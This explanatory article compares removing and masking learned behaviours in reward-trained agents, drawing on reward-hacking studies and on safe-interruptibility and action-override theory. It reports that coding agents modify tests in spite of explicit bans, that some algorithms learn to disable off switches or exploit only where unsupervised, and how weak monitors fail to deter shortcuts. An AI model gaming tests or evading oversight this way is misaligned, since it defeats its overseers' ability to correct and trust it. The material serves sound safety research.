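# Suppression and Override of Learned Behaviours in Reward-Trained AI Agents

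## What is the difference between removing a learned behaviour and masking it?

An AI agent trained by reward learns to repeat whatever raised its score, and its developers may later want to stop some of these behaviours. They can train the agent further, or leave it unchanged and control its actions from outside. With either method, the behaviour can disappear while whatever produced it stays in the network. Researchers in reinforcement learning (training by reward) and machine unlearning (removing the influence of particular training data from a trained model) have both encountered this problem, but they use different terms for it.

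A coding agent is a language model inside a program that lets it read files, edit them and run commands. Developers can train one on bugs from real software repositories and reward it when the test suite passes. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) explains that this method scales because no human has to judge the result, but that training reinforces anything that makes the tests pass, whether or not it is a real repair. An agent trained this way might learn to open the test file and rewrite the failing test. It would then receive full reward without fixing the bug, and its developers would want to stop the behaviour.

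Reward hacking is earning reward by a route the designers did not intend, and one well-documented form is exploiting the tests that check an agent's work. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, describes in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) how models from several developers changed tests or scoring code to get a higher score. For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built coding tasks whose tests contradict the written specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating. In one set, Claude Opus 4.1 passed half the tasks, and over 79% of the Claude models' cheating consisted of modifying the tests, which the instructions expressly forbade. Those models are now old, but *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds that current agents still exploit the tests that check them,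 sometimes while citing the prohibition in their written reasoning.

### Rewards, policies and action values

A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick its actions. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as a function that gives each possible action a probability in each state. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Editing a test is therefore a long sequence of actions, and the probability of the sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

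The reward is a number that comes back from the environment, here 1 for a passing test suite and 0 otherwise. The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole attempt. The action value, written Q(s, a), is the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. (OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an online course, sets out these definitions.)

Value-based methods such as Q-learning store an estimate of Q for every action, in a table when there are few situations and in a neural network when there are many. The agent then takes the action with the highest estimate. If one test is failing and the estimates are 0.9 for editing the test and 0.6 for repairing the function, the agent edits the test. After each action, the learning rule moves that action's estimate towards the reward just received plus the highest estimate in the next situation,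 usually discounted for delay. The developers can therefore look up the agent's preference for cheating. If they block the edit or stop rewarding it, what happens to the 0.9 depends on whether the learning rule still updates that entry.

Policy-gradient methods adjust action probabilities directly, raising an action's probability when an attempt goes better than expected and lowering it when it goes worse. Most also learn a value estimate, as OpenAI's *Part 2* notes, but it measures how good the current situation is, not how good each action is. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common choice for language models, learns no value estimate. It samples several answers to one prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

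Suppose the coding agent makes four attempts at one bug. One attempt edits the test and earns a reward of 1, while the other three try an honest repair, fail, and earn 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the cheating attempt gets a score of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or roughly +1.7, and each honest attempt gets about −0.6. The update uses these scores to make the cheating attempt's tokens more likely and the honest attempts' tokens less likely. The scores are not used again, and the network keeps no entry for the value of editing tests.

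A penalty for editing tests affects training only when the agent edits tests in a sampled attempt. Once such edits become too rare to appear in the samples, the penalty has no further effect, and any remaining inclination to make them stays in the network unless training on other attempts happens to weaken it.

In a language model, "the value of editing the tests" could mean three things. It could be a stored estimate, if the developers trained a value network alongside the policy, though such a network normally scores situations and isn't used when the finished model writes its answers. It could be the log-probability of the edit, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Anyone with access to the model's probabilities can compute this, but it measures how likely the model is to make the edit, not how much reward would follow. Or it could be an internal feature, a pattern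 of activity in the network that makes the edit more likely. Such a feature is the hardest of the three to find, but it matters most for removal because it can survive after the log-probability has fallen sharply on every prompt the developers tried.

Developers also train models without any reward, using supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of example outputs token by token. For the coding agent, the examples would be transcripts in which someone repairs the function and leaves the tests alone. Test editing becomes less likely only because other outputs become more likely. An informal forum post, *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models*, illustrates this with a model that has learned to imitate rude Larry and helpful Alice. After SFT on Alice-like answers, the model will sound like Alice, but it may still be able to imitate Larry. The post expresses doubt that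 this account holds for heavy reinforcement learning, which can produce strategies that resemble no one in the training text.

To test remedies under controlled conditions, researchers build model organisms, which are models they deliberately train to show a known fault. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained one to follow planted hints towards wrong answers in multiple-choice questions. In a 20-billion-parameter model, the share of otherwise correct answers that flipped to the planted one rose from 26% before this training to 70% after it. Because the experimenters know which fault they trained in, they can measure a remedy against it. However, the model may already have had a weaker form of the fault, since 26% of those answers flipped before the training.

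### Suppression, override, removal, masking

A learned behaviour has been removed if the agent has lost the value, disposition or representation that produced it and would have to learn the behaviour again. It is masked if it is absent but its source remains. Removal and masking are states the agent may end up in, while suppression and override are things developers do. Suppression is training that makes a behaviour rare, whatever happens to its internal source. Override stops or replaces an action from outside the learned policy, through an overseer, an action mask (a rule that makes certain actions unavailable), a filter or an instruction.

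Suppression can remove a learned behaviour, mask it, or do something in between. An override with no further training can only mask the behaviour, because it doesn't change the network's weights.

For the coding agent, removal means eliminating the tendency to change a test because it fails. The agent should still know how to edit a test file, because writing and updating tests is part of the job. A sensible standard of comparison is an agent with the same training in an environment where editing tests was never rewarded. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, defend a similar standard for unlearning, in which the treated model should be nearly indistinguishable from one retrained without the offending data. They would not call the coding case unlearning, since "stop cheating on tests" describes a policy rather than a definite set of training examples, but the idea of a comparison model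 still applies.

Authors use "removal" and "suppression" inconsistently, so a reader has to look at what a study measured. A paper by He and colleagues uses "suppression" in its title and "removal" in the last line of its abstract for the same results. Authors also classify gradient ascent differently, a method that runs ordinary training in reverse to make chosen outputs less likely. The survey *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) classes it as removal because that is its aim, while Yoon and colleagues class it as suppression because it lowers output probability. This disagreement is mostly about labels, since Ren and colleagues also discuss findings that many methods meant to remove may in practice only suppress. Another survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), distinguishes three levels, suppressed behaviour, weakened representations and true forgetting, and places most gradient-based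 methods at the first and lowest. The middle level is useful because a disposition may be only partly removed.

### Five ways to stop the test edits

The developers might begin with suppression, subtracting from the reward whenever a monitor catches the agent changing a test. This penalty makes the edits that the monitor catches less likely, but undetected edits still earn full reward. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, lists modifying tests and checking code among the shortcuts open to coding agents. Rogero, summarising the paper, reports that penalising specific patterns of hacking during training reduces the problem without eliminating it.

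Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on good examples is also a form of suppression, and it can work even if the examples never mention the unwanted act. But it may not remove the underlying disposition. The examples teach the agent what to do on similar bugs, so the disposition may remain even though those bugs no longer trigger it.

Blocking an action is an override. For example, developers can make test files read-only so that a model's edits have no effect. Zhong and colleagues achieved the same result by restoring the original tests before scoring. This worked best on models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by modifying tests. Other cheats remained possible, such as writing code that recognises a particular test and returns the expected answer. A block can also leave the model still attempting the blocked action. Gui sealed an environment so that no answer to the task could leak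 into it, but nearly every model tested still looked for a leaked answer. Counting only successful cheats would have missed these attempts. Gui attributes them to a shortcut learned in training environments where answers did leak, which is plausible, but the evidence comes from the agents' recorded actions and not from their training histories.

An output filter acts later, after the agent has written its patch, and might reject any patch that touches the test directory. The reward-hacking benchmark *EvilGenie* (2025) uses detection of edited test files as one of its three measures, and the same check could serve as a filter. In deployment, such a filter only overrides the behaviour. If the developers also run it during training and give rejected patches no reward, it acts on the policy as a penalty would, and the override becomes suppression.

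The last option is a ban in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every task. A ban changes no weights, so it belongs with the overrides. But unlike a read-only file, which stops the edit whatever the agent has learned, a ban works only through the agent's learned response to instructions. Its effect can therefore depend heavily on its wording. Zhong and colleagues compared four prompts, all of which told the agent not to modify the tests. GPT-5 cheated in over 85% of a set of impossible tasks with the two loosest prompts, but in only 1% with the strictest, which also told it to stop and report faulty tests. With that same strictest prompt, o3, an earlier OpenAI model, still cheated in 33%. In METR's results, which Rogero reproduces in a table, adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate of reward hacking unchanged at 80%.

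### Telling the two conditions apart

Masking and removal can look identical in daily use, but they predict different things in at least three places.

One way to tell removal from masking is to measure how quickly the agent relearns the behaviour. Researchers return the agent to an environment that rewards editing tests and compare it with a similar agent that never had the disposition. The two should take about as long to learn the trick if the disposition is gone. If it is only masked, the treated agent should learn faster, and the size of the gap is its relearning advantage. The comparison is necessary because a capable model may find the trick quickly in any case. He et al. retrain their treated models both on the data that first instilled the fault and on unrelated reasoning problems. The second procedure is closer to what happens to a released model, which users fine-tune for their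 own purposes.

Another test is whether the behaviour returns when the context changes. A removed disposition should stay absent when the prompt, the programming language or the length of the task changes, while a masked one may come back. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied models trained on code containing hidden security flaws, which is known to produce malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Further training on as many as 10,000 harmless conversations could make these models look well behaved on the standard questions, but prompts with coding cues still brought out malicious answers. Mixing in harmless material from the start had a similar result. When insecure code made up 20% of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions, but to 22% when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string.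 These models learned by imitation rather than reward, so the result applies to the test-editing agent only by analogy. The analogy is fairly close, though, because the malicious answers returned when prompts resembled the original training data, and developers can easily leave such prompts out of an evaluation.

The network itself may also hold traces of the old behaviour. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of its rules. The networks soon almost stopped producing the deleted rules, but they still represented a deleted rule and its permitted equivalents in nearly the same way internally. This changed only after orders of magnitude more training. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) uses information theory to reach a compatible conclusion,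 that adjusting the last stage of a model can make a piece of knowledge almost undetectable in the output, while the amount still present in the hidden layers depends on the rest of the network.

Finding the concept of test editing among a coding agent's activations proves very little about whether the behaviour was masked or removed, because a good agent ought to recognise a rewritten test when it reviews someone else's patch. An activation pattern that causes the agent to edit tests would indicate masking.

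Suppose the developers rerun the evaluation that first exposed the test edits and find none. This shows that the behaviour is rare under those conditions, although no edits in 200 independent attempts is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of about 1.5%, or some 1,500 edits in 100,000 similar tasks. More runs of the same evaluation would tighten that estimate, but they would not show whether the agent has lost the disposition. An agent that still had it would also make no edits if the disposition stayed inactive on prompts of this kind, which are the prompts the developers were training or filtering against.

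Yoon and colleagues describe the same mistake in unlearning research, where many evaluations assume a model has forgotten something once it stops giving the reference answer. Rephrasing the question or asking it in another language often brings the answer back. A low rate of the learned behaviour may also occur because the model can no longer answer questions correctly. When He and colleagues applied gradient ascent to the smaller of their hint-following models, only 0.6% of its otherwise correct answers still flipped to the planted one, but the model also got just 0.7% of the hinted questions right.

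## What happens to an action's learned value when the action is blocked or stops paying?

In a value-based agent, the learned value of an action is a single number, so one can calculate exactly what each intervention does to it. Q-learning changes the number by one rule. When the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, it sets

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

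Here α is the learning rate, γ is the discount on later reward, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The bracketed term is the gap between the old estimate and what the agent has just seen. The update closes a fraction α of that gap and leaves every other entry in the table unchanged.

### A shortcut worth 10

Suppose an agent makes one choice and then the episode ends. There is no next state, so the update rule simplifies to Q ← Q + α(r − Q), where the learning rate α is 0.1. The agent can take a shortcut for a reward of 10 or a safe action for a reward of 6. It has learned both values correctly and always takes the action with the higher estimate, so it takes the shortcut. The developers want it to stop.

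An overseer might intercept the shortcut every time and carry out the safe action instead, so that the agent receives 6. The effect on the shortcut's learned value depends on which entry the software updates. If it updates the entry for the action that took place, the safe action's estimate stays at 6 and the shortcut's stays at 10, however many times the overseer intervenes. The agent therefore keeps trying to take the shortcut, and it will succeed the first time the overseer is away.

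The software might instead update the entry for the action the agent chose. The shortcut then appears to yield a reward of 6, and each interception moves its learned value a tenth of the way to 6. After n interceptions the value is 6 + 4(0.9^n), which is 8.36 after five and 6.02 after fifty. It stays above the safe action's value, so the agent keeps choosing the shortcut. Once the overseer leaves, the shortcut yields 10 again, and choosing it ten more times raises its value from 6.02 to 8.61.

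The developers could instead dismiss the overseer and stop rewarding the shortcut, which animal researchers call extinction. The shortcut's learned value then falls by a tenth with each try, from 10 to 9, 8.1, 7.29, 6.56 and 5.90. After the fifth try the safe action has the higher value, so the agent switches to it. The agent updates the shortcut's value only when it takes the shortcut, so that value stays at 5.90, just below the safe action's, although the shortcut is now worth 0. The agent has stopped taking the shortcut completely after unlearning only 41% of its value.

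| Intervention | Entry that gets the update | Shortcut's value after 5 choices | After 50 choices | Agent's next choice if the shortcut is open and pays 10 again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer substitutes the safe action | The action that took place | 10 | 10 | Shortcut |
| Overseer substitutes the safe action | The action the agent chose | 8.36 | 6.02 | Shortcut |
| Shortcut pays 0 | The shortcut, while the agent still takes it | 5.90 | 5.90 | Safe action |

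The leftover estimate of 5.90 matters if the shortcut is rewarded again. A single try with a reward of 10 raises the estimate to 6.31, which is enough for the treated agent to prefer the shortcut again. An agent that started with an estimate of 0 would need nine such tries, eight more than the treated agent.

Exploration reduces this advantage. Most value-based agents occasionally take a random action, typically with a small fixed probability ε (known as ε-greedy exploration). If random choices lead the agent to the unrewarded shortcut another twenty times, the shortcut's value drops to 0.72. The agent has then lost almost everything it learned about the shortcut and would need eight rewarded tries to prefer it again. But exploration also lets a greedy agent discover that the shortcut gives rewards again.

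### Safe interruptibility

If the developers want the shortcut gone, leaving its learned value at 10 is a failure. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, wanted something close to this outcome because they were addressing a different problem. In their example, a warehouse robot can sort boxes indoors or fetch boxes from outside, and fetching earns more reward because it is more important. It rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, a person has to shut it down and carry it in. The robot loses the reward for those trips, so it has a reason to stay indoors. An agent with more options might learn to disable the button that stops it. The reward in this example is correct, but the person's interventions distort what the robot learns from it.

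Simply throwing away the interrupted episodes would not solve this, since, as Orseau and Armstrong note, that is likely to introduce a bias of its own. They instead treat an interruption as a temporary change of policy, so that the agent appears to have picked the substitute action itself. Write π for the agent's own policy, π_INT for the behaviour the operator imposes, I(s) for how strongly state s calls for an interruption (between 0 and 1), and θ for a cap on the probability that the interruption takes effect. The agent then acts according to the mixture

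θ I(s) π_INT + (1 − θ I(s)) π

An agent is safely interruptible if its own policy π still ends up optimal for the task without interruptions, so that it learns to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. This has to hold for any rule that triggers the interruptions and any behaviour the operator imposes, even as the interruptions become more reliable, with θ rising towards 1 on some suitable schedule.

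A two-state example in the paper shows why some learning rules lack this property. The discount factor is 0.5. In the first state, action b gives a reward of 0.9 and keeps the agent there, while action a gives 1 and leads to the second state. In the second state, a also gives 1, but an operator may force the agent to take b, which gives 0. Without interruptions, always taking a is worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. If the operator interrupts at least half the time, this falls to 1.75 or less, which is below the 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 from staying in the first state and taking b. An agent that includes the interruptions in its value estimates will therefore avoid the second state.

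Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, does let interruptions affect the values it learns. Q-learning updates an action's value using the highest estimate in the next state, while Sarsa uses the estimate for the action taken next, which during an interruption is the operator's choice. Sarsa therefore learns the value of its own policy with the interruptions mixed in. Q-learning's maximum doesn't depend on who picks the next action, which let Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. A small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too: the update uses a next action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the operator forced.

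The proof for Q-learning requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. An operator who always steps in prevents this, so θ, the probability that an interruption takes effect, must stay below 1 and rise slowly. For example, θ can grow as 1 − c′/log t, where t counts time steps and c′ is a constant, while random exploration shrinks at a similar rate. The agent then still takes forbidden actions occasionally, which over unlimited time is often enough to meet the proof's requirement.

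The theorem does not cover the agent in the shortcut example, because the overseer blocked every attempt. The agent's estimate stayed at 10 only because nothing updated it, and it would have stayed there even if the shortcut had stopped yielding reward. If the overseer had been there from the start, the agent would never have learned that the shortcut was worth 10. With a leaky block, by contrast, every shortcut that gets through yields a reward of 10 and confirms the estimate.

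Whether this is desirable depends on whether the reward is right. Orseau and Armstrong assume it is, and want the operator's interventions to leave the agent's learned values unchanged. When a coding agent earns reward by editing tests, the reward is wrong. A safely interruptible agent would still value the edit at full reward, because that is what the edit earns when nobody intervenes. Safe interruptibility keeps the agent from learning to evade the block, but it also preserves the unwanted value.

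### Overrides as modified actions

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends this analysis to almost any override. In the standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, the action the policy selects is always the action that happens. Langlois and Everitt's modified-action Markov decision process adds a function P_A(a | π, s), which gives the probability that action a takes place in state s when the agent's policy is π. They call π the virtual policy and the behaviour that results after modification the empirical policy.

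The function P_A can describe a ban on certain actions, a damaged motor, or a bottle of whisky that makes the agent stagger. Because it depends on the whole policy π, it can also describe a supervisor who tests how the agent would behave elsewhere before letting it proceed. An agent might respond by steering towards states where the override has less effect, for example by disabling an off switch. Langlois and Everitt call a tendency to learn this an adversarial state incentive. The agent might also change its own policy so that the override doesn't trigger, and they call a tendency to learn this an adversarial policy incentive.

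In an ordinary Markov decision process, the usual learning objectives all lead to an optimal policy. With overrides they come apart, and the reason is visible in the equations. Q-learning aims at values that satisfy

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max Q(s′, a′)]

where R is the reward for the action that took place and E averages over the possible next states. P_A appears nowhere in this equation, so its solution is the same with the override as without it. Virtual Sarsa, which is essentially the repaired Sarsa described above, replaces the maximum with an action drawn from the agent's own policy. P_A is absent there too, and Virtual Sarsa also learns to act as though its actions always went through.

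Empirical Sarsa updates its values using the next action that actually occurred, so P_A enters through the next step and the values correctly reflect future overrides. But it chooses its current action as if that action will be executed. It therefore has an incentive to avoid states with overrides, but not to disguise its policy within them. The one-step shortcut example has no next action, so all three methods would behave identically there.

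Evolution strategies do not learn values for actions. They generate variations of a policy, measure the total reward each one earns, and move the policy towards those that earn more. An override affects this total like anything else in the environment, so the method can respond to it in both ways.

These results show that an algorithm's response to overrides depends on whether the modified action enters its update. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), by Leike, Martic and colleagues, had attributed the difference between Q-learning and Sarsa to whether the algorithm is off-policy, meaning it can learn about one policy while following another, or on-policy. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample because it is on-policy and still ignores overrides.

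Convergence again requires the agent to take every action in every state infinitely often, and only actions that are carried out count. Langlois and Everitt point out that ε-greedy exploration no longer guarantees this, because the random actions can be overridden too. Empirical Sarsa's equations also sometimes have no solution, because the policy that looks best can trigger a modification that makes it look worst.

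### Simulated oversight, an off switch and a bottle of whisky

Langlois and Everitt tested the four algorithms in an environment they named Simulation-Oversight. The agent first chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time it lands in the one it did not choose. In simulation, completing the task honestly gives a reward of 0 and exploiting a flaw in the reward gives 1. In reality, the same actions give 2 and 3. Aborting carries a penalty of 3 in both. Whenever the agent enters the real task, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in simulation, and forces it to abort if it would exploit the flaw there.

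Each algorithm was trained 100 times, for ten million steps per run, and its runs all ended with the same policy. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa chose the real task and tried to exploit it, but the supervisor caught them constantly, and their average reward was close to −3. Empirical Sarsa chose the simulation and exploited it, earning a reward close to 1. Evolution strategies adapted to the supervision more fully and earned the highest reward of the four.

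Because of the order in which the software broke ties, all three value-based agents began by completing the real task honestly, which earned them about 2. They then switched to policies that earned less, because the supervisor didn't block every exploit. The agents took a random action 10% of the time and had three actions to choose from, so even when an agent preferred to exploit, the supervisor's check found no exploit in about one visit in fifteen. On those visits the real exploit went through and paid 3. On the other visits the −3 counted against aborting, because that was the action taken. The estimated value of exploiting therefore settled at 3, and nearly constant intervention never lowered it.

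Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably the most preferable agents here, despite their low reward, because their open attempts to exploit the faulty reward alert the overseer to the fault. That is a good reason to prefer them while the developers are still looking for faults. Once the fault is known, the developers have to correct the reward, since the override will never change what these agents have learned.

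Two more tests came from Leike and colleagues. In the off-switch environment, an agent walks down a corridor to a goal and has a 50% chance of being stuck partway until the episode ends. It can prevent this by making a detour to press a button. In the whisky-and-gold environment, gold is worth 50 and ends the episode, and a flask of whisky on the way is worth 5. Drinking it makes 90% of the agent's later actions random, so that it takes far longer to reach the gold. Langlois and Everitt used slightly altered versions and obtained these results:

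| Algorithm | What it uses to value the next step | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The highest estimate | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | An action drawn from its own policy | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | The action that took place | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Nothing; it compares total rewards | Yes | No |

No algorithm did what its designers would want in both environments. An agent should ignore modifications from a legitimate off switch but not self-inflicted damage, and these update rules don't distinguish the two. Virtual Sarsa's result for the off switch is less firm than it appears in the table, because individual runs fluctuated between strategies. Langlois and Everitt attribute this to a fixed learning rate.

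The original experiments used neural networks, and Q-learning's indifference to interruption depended on details of the software. Leike and colleagues trained Rainbow, a deep version of Q-learning, and A2C, a policy-gradient method. A2C learned to press the button and Rainbow did not, but Rainbow ignored the interruptions only after they changed its code to update on the action that had taken place instead of the one it had proposed. The same choice determines whether the shortcut's value stays at 10 or falls towards 6. They also had to switch off a standard feature that sums rewards over several steps before each update. With three-step sums, the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky because the later random actions affected its estimates.

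A block can also become a deterrent if it ends the episode. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) describes fine-tuning a policy under an expert who could hit an emergency stop. Even with the reward for interventions set to zero, treating a stop as the end of the episode made the policy avoid stops at the expense of almost everything else, and its success rate collapsed. A stopped policy loses all the reward it would have collected afterwards, so the stop effectively penalizes whatever triggered it.

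### Lifting an action mask

Agents that play strategy games often have thousands of actions, most of them impossible at any given moment. Developers mask the impossible ones. A policy network gives each action a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The mask replaces the logits of impossible actions with a huge negative number, so their probabilities become practically zero.

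*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) works through an example with four actions whose logits are all 1.0, so each has a probability of 0.25. If the agent takes the first action and receives a reward of 1, the policy gradient is [0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25], which raises the first logit and lowers the rest. If a mask forbids the third action, the other three each have a probability of 0.33 and the gradient becomes [0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33], which leaves the third logit unchanged.

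Suppose the developers take one step of size 1 along this gradient and then lift the mask. The logits are now 1.67, 0.67, 1.0 and 0.67, so the third action returns with a probability of 0.23. This is slightly lower than before the mask because the first action's logit rose, but the third action is now more likely than two actions that were never masked. If the agent has only two actions, a shortcut and a safe action, masking the shortcut gives the safe action a probability of 1 and a gradient of 1 − 1 = 0. Neither logit changes, so the shortcut returns with the same probability it had before the mask.

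Huang and Ontañón also removed the mask from agents after training. The agents played a small real-time strategy game and earned reward by harvesting resources, and the mask restricted which units they could select or target. Another group trained without a mask and received a penalty for invalid actions, set at one of four values including zero. The table gives averages over four runs and, for the group trained without a mask, reports the best result among the four penalties. Episodes last at most 200 steps.

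| Map size | Return with mask | Return after the mask is lifted | Selections of an invalid unit per episode after lifting | Best return with a penalty instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40 | 33.5 | 64 | 40 |
| 10 × 10 | 40 | 25.9 | 129 | 0.5 |
| 16 × 16 | 40 | 17.3 | 165 | 1.0 |
| 24 × 24 | 40 | 17.4 | 150 | 0.5 |

Huang and Ontañón emphasise that agents trained with a mask still did useful work after it was removed, and far more than the penalised agents on all but the smallest map. On the largest map, they chose valid units much more often than the roughly 1 in 300 expected by chance, so they had learned something about which units were valid. However, without the mask, most of their actions on the three larger maps were invalid. Penalised agents mostly avoided invalid actions, but on those maps they also harvested almost nothing, and the largest penalty seems to have discouraged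 exploration altogether.

This evidence is indirect for a shortcut that once earned reward. Selecting an invalid unit never earned any reward, so the agents had no learned preference for the mask to preserve. The experiment shows that agents don't learn from a mask to avoid the actions it blocks. The zero gradient implies that a mask would also preserve a learned preference, at least during updates in that state.

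In what Huang and Ontañón call naive masking, the agent chooses actions with the mask on, but the gradient is computed as if it were off. Each time an allowed action earns a reward, the forbidden action's logit falls in proportion to that action's probability, so this kind of masking also suppresses the action. These agents matched or nearly matched the return of agents trained with ordinary masking. But their policies changed much more abruptly between updates, and on the largest map they needed 49% of the training time to solve the task, compared with 18% for ordinary masking.

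Two recent papers reach compatible conclusions in other settings. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026), on factory scheduling, notes that training lowers the probability of a permitted action that turns out badly, but not of a masked one. *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (2026) derives the same result for an overseer who takes over completely at certain steps. Those steps contribute nothing to the gradient, so the policy can remain unreliable in the states where the overseer most often has to step in.

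### Neural networks share parameters

The zero gradient applies to a single state considered alone. A neural network uses the same parameters in every state, so training in one state changes behaviour in others. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) studies this effect without a mask. In its example, a corridor has a staircase at the end. Descending is useless everywhere in the corridor, so training lowers its probability there. If the network represents the staircase and the corridor similarly, the probability of descending at the staircase also falls, before the agent has ever reached it.

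They prove that under these conditions the probability is at most e^(−K)/n, where n is the number of actions and K is the total suppression from all updates so far. The proof assumes a simplified network whose logits are linear in its features. In the deep networks they trained, the features of states where an action was valid had correlations of 0.4 to 0.8 with those of states where it was invalid, which is high enough for the effect to occur. A bonus for keeping the policy random keeps the probability above a minimum but makes learning less efficient.

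Suppression can therefore affect behaviour it wasn't meant to change. A coding agent that loses reward for editing tests during bug fixes may also become less likely to edit them when a user asks for new tests, if the network represents the two situations similarly. This example extrapolates from games, but the mechanism requires only shared parameters.

A mask avoids that side effect because forbidden actions contribute nothing to the gradient, but it also doesn't train the network to recognize where an action is valid. Zabounidis and colleagues found that their masked networks barely distinguished states where an action was valid from states where it wasn't, with a correlation near 0.8, and that performance collapsed without the mask. When they also trained the network to predict which actions were valid, the correlation fell to about 0.4. With these predictions in place of the mask, the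 agent scored 43.2, compared with 43.9 with the true mask.

### What carries over to language models

A language model trained with GRPO has no table of action values in which a blocked action's value could stay unchanged. The theorems about Q-learning therefore don't apply to it, and no equally general result exists for it. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search methods can easily be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, an early policy-gradient method, on a problem where the override favours whichever actions the policy makes least likely. REINFORCE ended with an average reward of −0.54, slightly below the −0.46 of the algorithms that ignore overrides and far below the 0.55 of evolution strategies. They showed that it behaves differently from all the others but did not work out what it converges to.

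The question of which action gets the credit does carry over. In the earlier group of four attempts at one bug, one attempt edits the test and three honest repairs fail. Suppose an overseer intercepts the edit and repairs the function properly, so that the tests pass. If the developers then score the model's own tokens, the attempted edit receives about +1.7, the same score as if the cheat had worked, and training makes the model more likely to try it again. Crediting the chosen action had the opposite effect in the Q-learning example, where it pulled the shortcut's value down from 10 towards 6.

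Developers could instead leave the intercepted tokens out of the update, so that the attempt to edit is neither reinforced nor discouraged directly. Or they could train on the overseer's repair as though the model had written it. That would make the edit somewhat less likely, because the probabilities of all possible continuations add up to one, and a more likely repair leaves less for the rest. A Q-table has no such constraint, so the safe action there can earn its reward of 6 forever without changing the shortcut's learned value.

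Removing the reward also affects a GRPO-trained model differently from a Q-learning agent. If editing the test now receives 0 and one honest repair in the group of four succeeds, the edit scores about −0.6 and becomes less likely, though no faster than an honest repair that failed. If all four attempts fail, the average reward and every score are 0, so the model learns nothing from the group. A Q-learning agent would have lowered its estimate after each unrewarded attempt, whatever rewards its alternatives received. GRPO makes editing less likely only when another attempt in the group does better, so on bugs the model cannot solve, its tendency to edit tests may persist even though editing is no longer rewarded.

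A language model cannot realistically meet the requirement to try every action infinitely often, because it almost never sees the same text twice and has far too many possible continuations. It can learn about an action blocked in one situation only from other situations, through shared parameters. This could weaken the action or preserve it, and the theory of Q-tables gives no way to predict which.

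An override can also affect later behaviour without any training, if the policy has a memory. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) simulated a drone whose policy keeps a running summary of what it has observed. While a supervisor steers, the summary keeps updating from manoeuvres the policy did not choose. After the drone regained control, its risk of collision was higher than without the interruption. A memory redesigned to account for interruptions cut these later collisions by 74%. A language-model agent's memory is the transcript of its task, so when developers block a test edit, the failed attempt and the error message normally stay in the transcript and can influence everything the agent does next.

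## How does a reward-trained policy weigh a penalised action against its benefits?

A penalty lowers the reward for an action, and training favours whichever action has the highest reward after the penalty. Suppose a shortcut receives b more reward than honest work, a monitor catches it with probability p, and the developers subtract c from the reward each time it is caught. The shortcut's expected advantage is then b − pc. If b is larger than pc, a policy that maximises expected reward will keep taking the shortcut.

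An agent will take a penalised action whenever its extra reward exceeds the expected penalty. The agent in the previous section could take a shortcut for a reward of 10 or a safe action for 6, so b is 4. A penalty of 5 makes the safe action better if the monitor catches every shortcut. If it catches only 70% of them, the expected penalty is 3.5 and the shortcut is still better by 0.5. The developers could make the safe action better by raising the penalty to 6 or by improving the monitor until it catches more than 80% of shortcuts.

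Monitors also flag honest work by mistake, which lowers its expected reward. If a monitor flags honest work with probability f and the shortcut with probability p, and each flag carries a penalty c, the shortcut has the higher expected reward whenever its extra benefit b exceeds (p − f)c. A monitor that flags half of all attempts at random therefore doesn't deter the shortcut, however large the penalty, because p and f are equal.

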